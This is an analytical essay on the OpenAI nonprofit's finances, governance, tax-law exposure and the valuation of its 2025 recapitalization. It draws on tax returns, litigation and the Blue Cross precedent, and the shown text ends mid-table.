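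The returns mostly support this. The founders announced pledges of $1 billion in 2015, but the nonprofit reported about $130 million in gifts from 2016 through 2019. Its expenses rose from $11.2 million in 2016 to $28.7 million in 2017 and $51.5 million in 2018. Even before the really expensive models, gifts counted by the year of the pledge fell from about $53 million in 2017 to about $30 million in 2018, while spending nearly doubled. The reported totals don't show this drop because $20 million pledged in 2017 arrived late and was included in the 2018 total.

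OpenAI told the attorney general that the cost of developing GPT-3 ran "into the billions of dollars". That is hard to believe, because GPT-3 came out in 2020, only a year after Microsoft's first investment of $1 billion. But OpenAI's argument that it needed more than donations doesn't depend on that figure. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. No charity was likely to raise that much in donations for AI research.

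The need for capital explains why the nonprofit set up a company that could sell stakes, but not the terms. The nonprofit could have licensed its early work instead of contributing it, asked for a larger interest, or limited the equity that its own directors could receive. Investors might have refused any of these, since few people want to fund a company that doesn't own its core technology. Without the valuation or the negotiating papers, an outsider can't tell how hard the board negotiated.

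### Pay and staffing in 2024

By 2024 OpenAI's affiliates were paying the nonprofit directors who supervised them. Altman received $65,638 from related organizations and nothing from the nonprofit. Six of the nine directors each received between $127,500 and $143,702 from related organizations, and two who served for part of the year received less. OpenAI reported that these eight outside directors worked about five hours a week for the nonprofit and none for the affiliates, so the affiliates appear to have paid them for their work for the nonprofit. Adam D'Angelo, one of the eight and a director since 2018, had received nothing in any earlier year.

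The eight directors' fees came to $971,226, more than the nonprofit's entire revenue of $691,271 that year. If an affiliate pays the fees, the charity can use its own money for grants. But directors who might one day have to overrule or dismiss the company's managers are then paid by that company. Under the IRS definition, reasonable pay for serving on a board does not stop a director from being independent, and OpenAI counted eight of its nine directors as independent.

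The treasurer's pay followed the same pattern. Chris Clark spent a quarter of his 40-hour week on the nonprofit, which paid about 7% of his salary. The split favored the charity, and OpenAI described it as a "conservative estimate".

Salaries are only a small part of compensation, though. The pay figures leave out any equity that officers received, as Fortune (2024) noted about the previous year's return. The three people with profits interests in 2024 generally earn them by staying in their jobs. Under the form's instructions, charities should name such people and give the amounts, but OpenAI reported only the number of people.

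The return lists Brockman as a former director with $240,176 in pay from related organizations. At the Musk trial in 2026, he revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to OPB. He may well be one of the three, but the return doesn't confirm this.

### Inurement, private benefit and excess benefit

The rule on private benefit is looser than the ban on inurement. A charity may benefit outsiders, such as investors and suppliers, if the benefit is incidental, meaning that it is both necessary to the charity's work and small compared with the public good.

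The petitioners argued that OpenAI far exceeded this limit because Microsoft had a right to most of the early profits. They cited *Harding Hospital v. United States* (1974), in which a federal appeals court refused an exemption to a hospital that had mostly served the business interests of a group of doctors. OpenAI replied that it had negotiated every arrangement with Microsoft at arm's length and that profit always came second to the mission. An investor who puts in billions and gets a market return differs from doctors who get a hospital's help for free. But no fixed ratio defines "incidental", so it is hard to say how large a return would be too large.

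Before 1996, the IRS's main remedy for both problems was to revoke the charity's exemption, which punishes the charity and can leave the person who profited untouched. That year Congress added section 4958 to the tax code, which taxes the insider instead. It applies when a charity gives an insider more than it gets back, and the difference is called the excess benefit. Insiders include anyone who had substantial influence over the charity in the previous five years, their close relatives, and any company in which such people together hold more than 35%.

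The taxes are:

- 25% of the excess, which the insider pays;
- a further 200% if the insider does not undo the deal in time by repaying the excess with interest;
- 10% of the excess, up to $20,000 per deal, which falls on directors and other managers who knowingly approved it.

If Harbor Trust's president buys software worth $10 million from the trust for $6 million, she receives an excess benefit of $4 million. She owes $1 million in tax and must repay the $4 million with interest. If she doesn't repay it, she owes another $8 million in tax. The directors who knowingly allowed the sale owe at most $20,000 between them, which is a weak deterrent for a deal of this size.

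The law presumes that the price in a charity's deal was fair if directors with no conflict of interest approved the deal in advance, relied on an independent appraisal or data about comparable deals, and recorded their reasons at the time. The IRS then has to produce evidence that the price was unfair. In its 2020 return, OpenAI reported a process like this for executive pay, with a committee of disinterested directors and comparable data. For the 2019 transfer, it has described only the appraisal. If conflicted directors took part in the vote, or nobody kept proper minutes, the presumption would not apply, although the price could still have been fair.

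### When a transfer to an affiliate benefits an insider

Moving an asset to a controlled affiliate is not in itself an excess benefit transaction. The affiliate is not normally an insider, because the charity influences it, not the other way around. If Harbor Trust owns all of Harbor Labs and moves $100 million of software there, the value of its stake rises by the same amount, so it loses nothing.

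Suppose investors and staff also own stakes in Harbor Labs, and the trust receives an interest worth $60 million for its $100 million of software. The other owners gain $40 million between them. If the trust's president owns a tenth of the other owners' combined stake, $4 million of that gain is hers, and the IRS could tax it unless it was part of reasonable pay for her work. If she and other insiders are entitled to more than 35% of Harbor Labs' profits, the company counts as an insider too, and the whole $40 million is an excess benefit.

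The equity grant can also be a problem, even if the charity got a fair price for its assets. Under the regulations, pay from an affiliate counts as pay from the charity if the charity controls the affiliate. The test for control is very similar to the ownership test behind OpenAI's answer that it had no "controlled entity". If that answer was right, the rule probably would not have covered equity that the partnerships granted to directors. The IRS could still have argued that the charity provided the equity indirectly, because the regulations also cover benefits provided through an intermediary. That rule could apply if a charity gives assets to a partnership on the understanding that the partnership will reward the charity's insiders.

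Brockman's $30 billion stake does not show that anyone broke these rules. If a contract fixes the terms of someone's pay, the IRS judges whether those terms were reasonable based on what people knew when they agreed to them, and in 2019 a stake in an unprofitable research lab was unlikely to pay off. OpenAI's profits interests had a liquidation value of zero at grant, which shows how far their eventual value depended on later growth. The zero is a tax convention, not an estimate of what the interests were worth, since people will pay for a small chance of a very large sum. According to Bloomberg Government, Musk's lawyer told the jury that Microsoft's money had let Altman and Brockman enrich themselves. But to establish an excess benefit, the IRS would have to show that the charity, directly or through an affiliate, gave more than it received.

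OpenAI reported no excess benefit transactions for 2020 or 2024. On both years' forms, it also answered no to the question about unreported transactions of this kind from earlier years.

### Control of joint ventures

A charity that puts most of its work into a venture with investors also has to keep control of that venture. The IRS set out the test in Revenue Ruling 98-15, which compares two imaginary charities that each contribute a hospital to a company co-owned with a for-profit partner. The first keeps its tax exemption because it picks three of the five directors and the company's governing documents put the community's health ahead of profit. The second loses its exemption because it picks only three of six directors, the documents have no such clause, and a subsidiary of its partner runs the hospital.

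The US Tax Court reasoned similarly in *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner* (1999). A charity had an equal say in running a surgery center with a for-profit company, whose affiliate managed the center under a long contract. The court decided that the charity had given up effective control and did not qualify for tax exemption, and an appeals court agreed. In a 2003 case about St. David's, a Texas hospital system, another appeals court also treated control as the central question.

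OpenAI built its structure to resemble the charity that passes the test, with the nonprofit in control and the charitable purpose given priority. In its 2020 return, and again the next year, OpenAI also said that it prevented the partnership from "engaging in activities that would jeopardize the organization's exemption". By 2024 OpenAI no longer listed that safeguard and relied instead on keeping the subsidiaries' activities from flowing through to the nonprofit. The change makes sense for a group that had started selling products on a huge scale, because it is easier to keep the subsidiaries' activities separate from the nonprofit than to keep a promise about what those activities will be.

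OpenAI also contradicted itself on the 2024 return, stating that it had no written joint-venture policy for its subsidiaries but ticking "yes" to whether it had followed one. It ticked "no" to the same question in 2020.

Even the petitioners accepted that the 2019 structure was technically lawful, because the nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. But they argued in the *Petition for Attorney General Action* that the board lost that control in November 2023, when people with a financial interest in the company overturned its decision to dismiss Altman. OpenAI replied that a board with an independent majority had controlled the group throughout, and that the board had more directors and stricter conflict-of-interest rules afterward. The ruling and the hospital cases are of limited help in resolving this dispute, because they depend on votes, governing documents and management contracts,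 and none involved a board that had all the votes but reversed itself after staff threatened to leave.

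## What the nonprofit received in exchange

In October 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit gave up its claim on profits above the caps in exchange for 26% of OpenAI Group PBC and a warrant for more shares. Judging the trade requires valuing the old claim, and there was no market for claims like it.

### Fair market value

Fair market value is the price an informed buyer and seller would agree on when neither is forced to deal. A charity has to get at least this much when it transfers assets to private parties, because its assets must stay in charitable use. *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure* (Beaty, 2024) explains that if a charity turns into a business, the business generally has to pay another charity the fair market value of the assets. Some nonprofit experts argued that OpenAI's subsidiaries would owe that price for any assets they took over, even if the nonprofit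 survived. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, promised at the time that the nonprofit would receive "full value for its current stake".

The argument over whether OpenAI was "converting" is less important than it sounds. In its April 2025 countersuit against Elon Musk, OpenAI called the claim false because the nonprofit would continue to exist and would be among the best-resourced nonprofits in history. This is a fair point about legal form, but a charity can continue to exist and still sell its assets for too little.

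The two usual ways to value a stake in a company do not work well for what the nonprofit held. One is to look at recent sales of similar stakes. The other is to forecast the cash the stake will bring in and discount it for delay and risk.

Buyers often pay extra for control of a company because it lets them replace the managers or steer the profits. A charity that controls a company for the sake of a mission can't properly use that control to enrich itself, and it can't sell it to just anyone. Control of OpenAI might therefore be worth tens of billions of dollars to a rival but bring the nonprofit no cash. OpenAI says the nonprofit kept control and was owed nothing for it. Critics think the nonprofit lost some control, and whether it did depends more on the governance terms than on any price.

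The claim on profits above the caps is also hard to value because it pays nothing in most scenarios and an enormous sum in a few. Two honest valuers who disagree slightly about the chance of such a payout can reach estimates hundreds of billions of dollars apart.

### How the capped-profit structure paid out

OpenAI's first outside investors in 2019 could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Suppose one invested $10 million, capping its return at $1 billion, and its stake entitled it to 1% of the company's payouts.

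1. OpenAI pays its costs and reinvests as much as it likes. In a year without a payout, the investor gets nothing.
2. By the time the company has paid out $1 billion in total, the investor has its $10 million back.
3. At $50 billion in total payouts, the investor has received $500 million.
4. At $100 billion it reaches its $1 billion cap, and its payments stop.
5. Its 1% of every later payout goes to the nonprofit. At $300 billion an ordinary shareholder would have had $3 billion, but this investor keeps $1 billion and the nonprofit gets the other $2 billion.

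Once every investor and employee has reached a cap, the nonprofit receives everything.

Most of what outsiders know about the terms of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI comes from a filing by Musk's lawyers, which Heath (2026) quotes at length in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. The filing is detailed but gives only one side's account. It says Microsoft's returns were capped at 20 times its first $1 billion, 6 times the $2 billion it added in 2021, and 6 times the $10 billion of 2023 "to start", with this last cap rising by 20% a year. Microsoft was first entitled to 75% of profits until it had recovered its investment, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI is not so open*. After that, according to the filing, Microsoft was to get 49% of profits and the nonprofit 2% until outside investors had received all their returns, a total of $261 billion.

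If the 20% annual increase compounds, the $60 billion limit on the 2023 investment becomes about $149 billion after five years and $372 billion after ten. The amount payable ahead of the nonprofit could therefore grow faster than the company paid it down.

### The old claim against a 26% stake

In a simple model of the exchange, let K be the most that investors and employees could receive under their caps, and V the total the company ever distributes. The nonprofit's old claim was worth max(0, V − K), the amount left after K, if any. Its new stake is worth 0.26V. The two are equal when V − K = 0.26V, or V = K/0.74. If V is higher, the old claim is worth more.

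A reasonable value to try for K is $500 billion. According to Musk's lawyers, Microsoft's technology chief gave that number in November 2018, after a dinner with Sam Altman, as the limit on returns in OpenAI's planned structure. The break-even point is then about $676 billion. It falls to about $353 billion if K is $261 billion, the figure in the later filing, which is also included in the table.

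| Total distributed (V) | Old claim if K = $500 billion | Old claim if K = $261 billion | 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $0 | $139 billion | $104 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $415 billion | $176 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $739 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With K at $500 billion, the nonprofit gains $104 billion from the exchange if OpenAI distributes $400 billion, and loses $240 billion if OpenAI distributes $1 trillion. If those were the only two possible outcomes, the old claim would be better if the chance of the larger one were above about 30%. If the larger outcome were $5 trillion instead, that threshold would drop to just over 3%.

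The model leaves out a good deal:

- **The small investment interest.** If the nonprofit really got 2% of profits before the caps, its old claim was worth $8 billion at V = $400 billion, not zero. At $1 trillion the addition makes no difference, because the others have already taken their full $500 billion.
- **Timing.** The old claim paid last, while the new stake shares in every payout. Suppose OpenAI distributes $1 trillion evenly over 20 years. With K at $500 billion, the old claim pays nothing for the first ten years and $50 billion a year after that, and the stake pays $13 billion a year throughout. Discounted at 10% a year, the old claim is worth $118 billion today and the stake $111 billion. At 15% the stake is well ahead, $81 billion to $62 billion.
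- **Risk.** An owner who has to fund grants every year might reasonably prefer the steadier asset, even if its average payoff is lower.
- **The warrant**, which adds to the new side only if the company grows enormously.
- **Control**, which the nonprofit says it held before and after.

Because of timing, the discount rate matters as much as any forecast of OpenAI's success.

OpenAI has published almost none of the inputs. It announced the 100-times cap for its first investors, but not K, the later caps, the yearly increase or the nonprofit's share before the caps. It also has not released a forecast of distributions or the discount rate its advisers used. The $261 billion figure is a poor guide to K in October 2025 because it covers only outside investors and dates from the 2023 agreement.

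### The terms of October 2025

At the closing, the nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion and Microsoft's 27% stake about $135 billion. Both imply a company value of about $500 billion. In a deposition quoted by Heath, Altman called that valuation "the willing buyer-willing seller market price", which is close to the definition of fair market value. But the buyers were pricing interests held by investors and employees, not the nonprofit's claim, which nobody was selling.

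Employees did well out of the change too, as standard equity replaced their capped profit participation units, according to the National Law Review.

Under the terms in the Musk filing, Microsoft's three investments had starting caps of $20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion, or $92 billion in total. Two yearly increases of 20% would bring the total to about $118 billion if they applied only to the last investment, and about $132 billion if they applied to all three. Microsoft exchanged a right to receive at most that much, at some future date, for shares immediately worth $135 billion. This comparison makes the critics' case look somewhat stronger than it is, because the caps would have kept rising.

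Microsoft also gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider and its rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware, Fortune (2025) reported, though OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft keeps a 20% share of OpenAI's revenue until an independent panel verifies that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*. OpenAI pays that share before there is any profit for its shareholders, including the nonprofit.

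The same article describes the pressure on OpenAI to reach a deal. SoftBank had committed $40 billion, half of which depended on the restructuring and an end to the caps. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent, which gave Microsoft a strong bargaining position, but it needed the nonprofit's consent just as much.

OpenAI says that independent financial advisers counseled the nonprofit's board and that the board approved the terms unanimously. It doesn't name the advisers, and it hasn't published a valuation or a fairness opinion, which is a letter from a bank or valuation firm stating that a price is fair to one side of a deal. It also didn't publish the valuation behind the 2019 transfer.

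### The warrant

The warrant is meant to replace some of the upside that the nonprofit lost when the caps were removed. OpenAI describes it as a right to buy shares at a set price, and says the nonprofit will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The further the share price is above the set price when the warrant expires, the more equity the nonprofit gets.

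Suppose a warrant covers 100 million shares that start at $10 each, with a set price of $100. If the shares trade at $90 after 15 years, the warrant is worthless. If they trade at $125, the holder gains $25 per share, or $2.5 billion in total, which the company can pay with 20 million shares. At $200, the gain is $10 billion, or 50 million shares.

Ten times OpenAI's valuation at the recapitalization is $5 trillion. The company would have to be worth more than that to meet the test, because the test uses the share price and OpenAI will issue new shares along the way. OpenAI's description also suggests that only the price at the end counts, so the nonprofit would receive nothing if the price peaked in year eight and then slumped.

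OpenAI has not published the warrant's set price or the number of shares it covers, and without the latter nobody can say how much of the lost upside the warrant replaces. Of the $167 billion on the nonprofit's latest tax return, $26.8 billion was for rights to shares, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), describes the holdings as equity and warrants. If $26.8 billion is the estimated value of this warrant, the standard formula for pricing options implies that it covers shares equal to roughly a tenth to a quarter of the company, assuming interest rates of 4% and a share price that moves by 40% to 60% a year. OpenAI's valuers may have used a different method.

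*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron) uses leaked 2025 accounts to report a $41.55 billion loss from changes in the value of "convertible interests and warrant liability", but doesn't say who held the warrant. A public prospectus would probably describe the warrant's terms, but OpenAI filed its draft confidentially in June 2026, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026).

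### Musk's bid

On February 10, 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board unanimously rejected the offer four days later. It is the only publicly known large outside offer for the nonprofit's position, so it deserves some weight as evidence of the price.

The value the bid implies for the nonprofit's position depends on which valuation of OpenAI is used. The bid was 62% of the $157 billion valuation from October 2024, the most recent funding round at the time, and about 32% of the $300 billion valuation from the SoftBank round announced the month after the bid. At the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, those percentages would make the nonprofit's position worth $310 billion or $162 billion. The nonprofit received $130 billion in shares plus the warrant.

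Musk's offer is an imperfect benchmark for what the nonprofit received. Musk ran a competitor, xAI, and was already suing OpenAI. His lawyers said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI remained a charity, so it may have been mainly a way to raise the price of restructuring. He was also bidding for control, which the nonprofit kept in October. According to The Mendocino Voice, OpenAI's lawyer pointed out at trial that Musk had made the bid with several for-profit investors. A charity could reasonably refuse to sell control of an AI lab to such a group at any price.

 

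### The dispute over the price

The critics' case depends on scenarios in which OpenAI succeeds more than any normal company has. Transformer reported that Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. He reasons in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit held most of the profit interests, and that a valuation including them would have been well over $500 billion.

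This argument is stronger than it may look. OpenAI's founders started it because they thought artificial general intelligence could transform the economy, and the caps were written for that outcome. A board that believes in its mission can hardly put the chance of a $5 trillion payout below 3%, and in the simple model any higher chance favors the old claim. The warrant recovers only part of the difference. If it covers 20% of the existing shares and the share price rises twentyfold, making the company worth about $10 trillion, the nonprofit would own about a third of OpenAI. The old claim would have given it roughly 95% of the value.

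Not For Private Gain (2026) also argues that the caps limited how much influence investors would have if OpenAI became exceptionally powerful, and that no payment to the nonprofit restores that limit. The coalition concedes that the nonprofit's stake, which it valued at close to $200 billion by September 2026, lets the charity start spending sooner.

OpenAI's defenders can point out that the company had no profits to share. According to Zitron, it lost $20.92 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion. Hundreds of billions of dollars had to go to others before the nonprofit received more than a small share, and the limit on Microsoft's returns kept rising. The nonprofit's shares have value now, and it can sell some to pay for grants. It could not easily do that with its earlier claim on profits, which had no market.

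They can also argue that the old claim was worth less than its terms suggest because the caps made it harder to raise money. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because of its structure, although press reports had described the October 2024 round as oversubscribed. The SoftBank condition is better evidence, since $20 billion depended on it. If OpenAI would have fallen behind its rivals without that money, the right comparison is between 26% of a well-funded company and everything above the caps in a weaker one.

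Critics can argue that the profit caps were too generous or that the profits above them were worth a fortune, but each argument weakens the other, which helps the defense. At trial, Musk said capped returns were acceptable unless the caps were so high that profits were effectively unlimited, according to The Mendocino Voice. His lawyers quoted Microsoft's finance chief, who had written that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies". If the caps were too high to matter, the nonprofit's claim to profits above them was worth little, and it gave up little by trading that claim.

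At the trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI, his expert David Schizer testified that OpenAI's practices were out of line with nonprofit custom and that the nonprofit had been treated unfairly in its dealings with the company and Microsoft. John Coates, a Harvard law professor called by OpenAI, replied that some of Schizer's opinions lacked quantitative analysis, as Local News Matters reported. The jury did not have to settle the disagreement because it decided the case on the time limit for filing suit, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

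On the available numbers, a 26% stake is a defensible price for someone who expects OpenAI to become a very large company of a familiar kind, but a poor one for someone who expects it to reshape the economy. The process is harder to defend than the price. A nonprofit lawyer told Beaty that regulators often defer to a board's judgment when none of its members stands to gain, and Altman reportedly took no equity in the new company, which supports deference here. But the nonprofit's directors were negotiating with a company that most of them also directed, and the public has only the directors' word that the advisers thought the terms were fair.

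### Blue Cross of California

California had a similar dispute in the 1990s over Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer. Blue Cross moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and sold about a fifth of WellPoint's shares to the public in 1993. It kept the other four fifths and remained a nonprofit, so it argued that it had not converted and did not have to set anything aside for charity. The state's Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans, at first accepted this.

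Consumer groups and state legislators objected that a charity's assets were now being used to run an ordinary business. The department changed its position and pressed Blue Cross to commit the full value of those assets to charitable work. The department had leverage because Blue Cross needed its approval to complete the change to for-profit status. In 1996 two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, received that value in a mix of cash and WellPoint stock worth more than $3 billion.

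The regulators had an easier valuation job than their successors did with OpenAI. WellPoint's shares traded every day, so their market price was public. Blue Cross also held ordinary stock, with no profit caps to account for. The foundations were to sell their shares over time, so nobody had to put a price on keeping control for a mission.

The Blue Cross case still suggests that a nonprofit's survival doesn't show whether it received what it was owed. The first plan left the nonprofit in place with 80% of the company, but charity received billions of dollars only after the state asked what the assets were worth and who would benefit from them.

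## What the nonprofit's tax return shows

The annual tax return of OpenAI's nonprofit has been the main regular source on what the charity owns and how it deals with its affiliates. It has mattered more than a tax form usually does because OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly, unlike WellPoint's, whose price anyone could look up in a newspaper in the 1990s.

Form 990 has twelve pages of core questions and a set of lettered schedules that a charity attaches when its answers require them. Most of the questions cover only the charity itself, so the form suits a charity that runs a food bank much better than one with 13 companies beneath it.

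### Filing dates and penalties

Section 6033 of the tax code requires nearly every tax-exempt organization other than churches to file a return each year. Section 6104 requires the IRS to make the return public, and requires the organization to show its three latest returns and its original application for exemption to anyone who asks. Someone who asks in person should normally get a copy the same day, and someone who writes should get one within 30 days. The organization can charge for copying and postage, and it doesn't have to provide copies if it posts the documents online.

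A nonprofit's return for a calendar year is due on May 15 of the following year, but filing a one-page form automatically extends the deadline by six months. OpenAI used this form to move the deadline for its 2022 return to November 15, 2023, and it tends to use nearly all of the extra time. It submitted its 2021 return on November 15, 2022, the last possible day. It signed its 2023 return two days before the deadline. It signed its 2024 return on Monday, November 17, 2025, which was the deadline because the 15th was a Saturday. This is legal and common, but it means that a deal made in January 2024 might not appear in a return for 22 months.

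Sam Altman signed the 2024 return 20 days after the recapitalization, so it uses the charity's new name but still describes the capped-profit structure as current. Someone also seems to have replaced "OpenAI" with "OpenAI Foundation" throughout the text. As a result, the old OpenAI Scholars program appears as "OpenAI Foundation Scholars", and the nonprofit is described as the governing body "for all of OpenAI Foundation", which would mean it governs only itself.

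The financial penalties are small for a charity this rich. Before adjustments for inflation, a late or incomplete return costs $20 a day, up to $10,000 or 5% of the year's gross receipts, whichever is less. For organizations with receipts above $1 million, it costs $100 a day, up to $50,000. Refusing to show a return to the public costs $20 a day, up to $10,000 per return, plus $5,000 if the refusal is willful. A much bigger threat is that an organization automatically loses its tax exemption if it files nothing for three years in a row. Whoever signs a return does so under penalties of perjury, so its figures carry more weight than those in a blog post.

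### The balance sheet

At the end of 2024, the nonprofit had $14,088,973 in cash, $233,142 in intangible assets and $342,921 in other assets. OpenAI did not say what the intangible assets were. It did not have to describe the other assets, because the IRS asks for details only when they reach 5% of total assets, and these were about 2%. A year earlier they were above 5%, and OpenAI identified them as $1,608,998 that an affiliate owed the nonprofit.

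The nonprofit put no value on its controlling interest in OpenAI, which may have been worth more than $100 billion. Ordinary accounting can explain this. Charities generally fill in the balance sheet from their own books, which usually start from what an asset cost. The nonprofit had received its interest in exchange for research that it had already recorded as an expense, so the cost was close to zero. Another common method would have adjusted that figure each year for the nonprofit's share of the affiliates' profits and losses, but OpenAI reported that this share was also zero.

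A year later, when OpenAI was still a private company, the same nonprofit reported $167 billion, which book value doesn't explain. The most likely reason is that the nonprofit received a new asset in the recapitalization, and accountants normally record assets received in an exchange at fair value. The difference between the two returns therefore doesn't show whether the nonprofit made or lost money on the exchange.

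### Mission and accomplishments

The IRS also asks each charity to state its mission and describe what it achieved. In its 2023 return, OpenAI gave its mission as building AI "that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". For 2024 it dropped "safely" and the clause about financial return, and wrote only that its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The shorter version is close to the wording of OpenAI's 2018 charter, so OpenAI could fairly say that it isn't new. But OpenAI signed the 2024 tax return just after removing the caps on investors' profits, and it gave no reason for the change.

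The nonprofit takes credit for the whole group's achievements. Its accomplishments for 2024 include an early version of the video model Sora, free access to the o1-mini model and a new method of safety training. For 2023 it listed "over $15M of financial support" to outside groups, in grants and free use of OpenAI's models. Its own grants that year came to $2.6 million. The spending figures cover only the nonprofit, so they leave out what the affiliates spent on the products it lists.

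The return gives the most detail about grants, because a charity has to name every US organization to which it gave more than $5,000. OpenAI listed 22 grants for 2024, worth $7.6 million. About $4.9 million of this was for "superalignment" research, meaning work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and the universities that received it included Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. The return lists even a $50,000 grant to Recidiviz, a criminal justice nonprofit, but it doesn't give OpenAI Global's revenue.

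### Part VI and the board

Part VI covers governance, including the size of the board, how many directors are independent, and whether the charity has policies on matters such as conflicts of interest. The tax code doesn't require most of these policies, as the IRS states on the form, but charities face some pressure to adopt them because their answers are public.

In its 2022 return, the OpenAI nonprofit, which controlled the company that had just released ChatGPT, disclosed that it had no written whistleblower policy and would adopt one "as part of an overall governance update". The affiliates that employed nearly everyone may have had their own policy, but Part VI of the return covers only the nonprofit. By the next return, the nonprofit had a policy, and an audit committee of independent directors reviewed the return instead of the accounting team and the board.

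The return shows little about the board crisis of November 2023. The number of voting directors fell from nine at the end of 2022 to three at the end of 2023. In a supplementary schedule, OpenAI listed the dates on which people joined and left. It recorded Altman as a director and chief executive through November 19, two days after the board had announced his dismissal, and as chief executive again from November 29. Emmett Shear, who ran the company in between, earned $3,720. The IRS doesn't ask why directors leave, and OpenAI didn't give reasons.

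The 2024 return doesn't describe the recapitalization either. OpenAI answered yes to the question of whether it had significantly changed its governing documents since filing the previous return, a period that included the October 2025 recapitalization. The only change it described was OpenAI, Inc.'s new name, OpenAI Foundation. If the nonprofit also changed its powers or its directors' duties in that period, the return was the natural place to report it.

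OpenAI answered no when asked whether the nonprofit had "local chapters, branches, or affiliates", although the same return lists 13 controlled companies. The answer is probably correct, because the question is about bodies such as the local branches of a national charity. But answering no meant OpenAI could skip the follow-up question about written policies to keep such bodies in line with the charity's purpose.

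### From "upon request" to "as required by law"

In the last part of Part VI, the IRS asks whether the charity makes its governing documents, conflict of interest policy and financial statements available to the public, and if so, how. It does not require the charity to make them available.

OpenAI answered "Documents available upon request" for 2021 and 2022. For 2023 and 2024, it answered that no documents were available "except as required by law".

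Wired tested the earlier promise by asking OpenAI for the documents in December 2023. The magazine reported the next month that OpenAI had said its policy had changed and had supplied only a narrow financial statement that left out most of its operations. A spokesperson said that since 2022 OpenAI had followed industry practice by not distributing other internal documents. If that date is right, the returns did not match OpenAI's practice. OpenAI filed its 2021 return in mid-November 2022 and did not have to file the next one until a year later, and in both it promised to provide documents on request. Much of the supplementary text is nearly identical from year to year, so someone may have copied the old answer.

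The law still gives the public access to the original application for exemption, which has to include the articles of incorporation and any bylaws from that time. Delaware also sells copies of later amendments to the articles. The public has no federal right to the current bylaws, the conflict of interest policy or the financial statements. The conflict policy is probably the most important of these in a group where most of the charity's directors also direct the company.

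California requires a charity to have an audit of its financial statements, and to make it available to the public, in any year when its revenue reaches $2 million. The nonprofit's revenue fell from $5.4 million in 2023 to $0.7 million in 2024, which could explain why it reported an audit for 2023 but only an accountant's compilation or review for 2024. If so, the charity avoided an audit because it received few gifts, an odd result given that it controls a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

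### Schedules A and B

A charity uses Schedule A to show why it is not a private foundation. The OpenAI Foundation's Schedule A reports 86.75% public support. If one person's gifts over the five years covered exceed 2% of total support, the charity can't count the excess as public support. For OpenAI's nonprofit, 2% was about $177,000. The limit does not apply to gifts from governments or other publicly supported charities.

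OpenAI entered zero for gifts above the limit, even though $5,023,159 of its support came in as gifts in a single year, 2023. That sum would have had to come from at least 29 donors for all of them to stay within the limit. It seems more likely that most of the money came from another public charity, such as a donor-advised fund, where a donor deposits money and recommends grants. If one ordinary donor had given all of it, the nonprofit's public support would have been 32.1%, just under a third. It would then have had to pass a fallback test, which requires only 10% but also depends on facts such as whether the board represents the public.

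Schedule B would show who gave the money, because it names the large donors. OpenAI had to complete it for the IRS for 2023, but a public charity can remove the names from the copy it shows to the public, so outsiders can't check who the donors were.

### Schedules J, L and N

Schedule J breaks down the pay of a charity's best-paid insiders, including pay from related organizations. It covers only people with a role at the charity, so it omits someone who runs research at an affiliate and has no such role, however large their salary.

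Schedule L covers deals with insiders, including loans, grants and purchases. OpenAI reported none for 2023 or 2024, and there is no particular reason to doubt this, since a charity with one or two employees buys little. The affiliates do nearly all of the group's buying, and the schedule doesn't cover their own deals with insiders.

A charity files Schedule N when it closes down, or when it sells, exchanges or gives away more than a quarter of its net assets. The IRS excludes ordinary charitable grants from that test, so OpenAI's nonprofit correctly reported neither for 2024, although it made grants equal to 36% of its opening net assets.

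Schedule N could be far more important for 2025. That October, the nonprofit exchanged its claim on profits above the caps, by far its most valuable asset. A charity that completes the schedule has to describe what it disposed of, give the fair market value and explain how it determined that value. It also has to disclose whether its directors or officers have a role in the organization that received the asset. If OpenAI completed it for the recapitalization, the schedule would show what OpenAI thought the old claim was worth, which OpenAI has never announced. The IRS uses market value to determine whether a charity has disposed of more than a quarter of its net assets, so OpenAI would have a weak argument if it said the schedule didn't apply because, for instance, the claim had no value on its books.

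### Schedule R

Schedule R lists the charity's related organizations. The charity is also supposed to report its percentage ownership of each one and its share of that company's income and year-end assets. If Harbor Trust reports that it owns 60% of a corporation and that its share of the income is $30 million, a reader can work out that the corporation's total income was $50 million.

For 2023 and 2024, OpenAI left all of these columns blank for every company. The blanks may stand for zeros. In the 2022 return, OpenAI entered zeros for its share of income and assets but left the ownership percentages blank. Zero is plausible for the partnerships because OpenAI said they allocated no income to the nonprofit, and an interest acquired in exchange for fully expensed research can be worth zero for tax purposes.

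This is harder to believe for OpenAI LLC, which is taxed as a corporation, unless others owned the company and the nonprofit only managed it. The missing percentage would have shown whether that was the case.

Schedule R also covers transactions. A charity ticks yes or no for 19 types of dealing with its related organizations and, in some cases, adds the amounts. OpenAI gave these figures, with a dash where it gave none:

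| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
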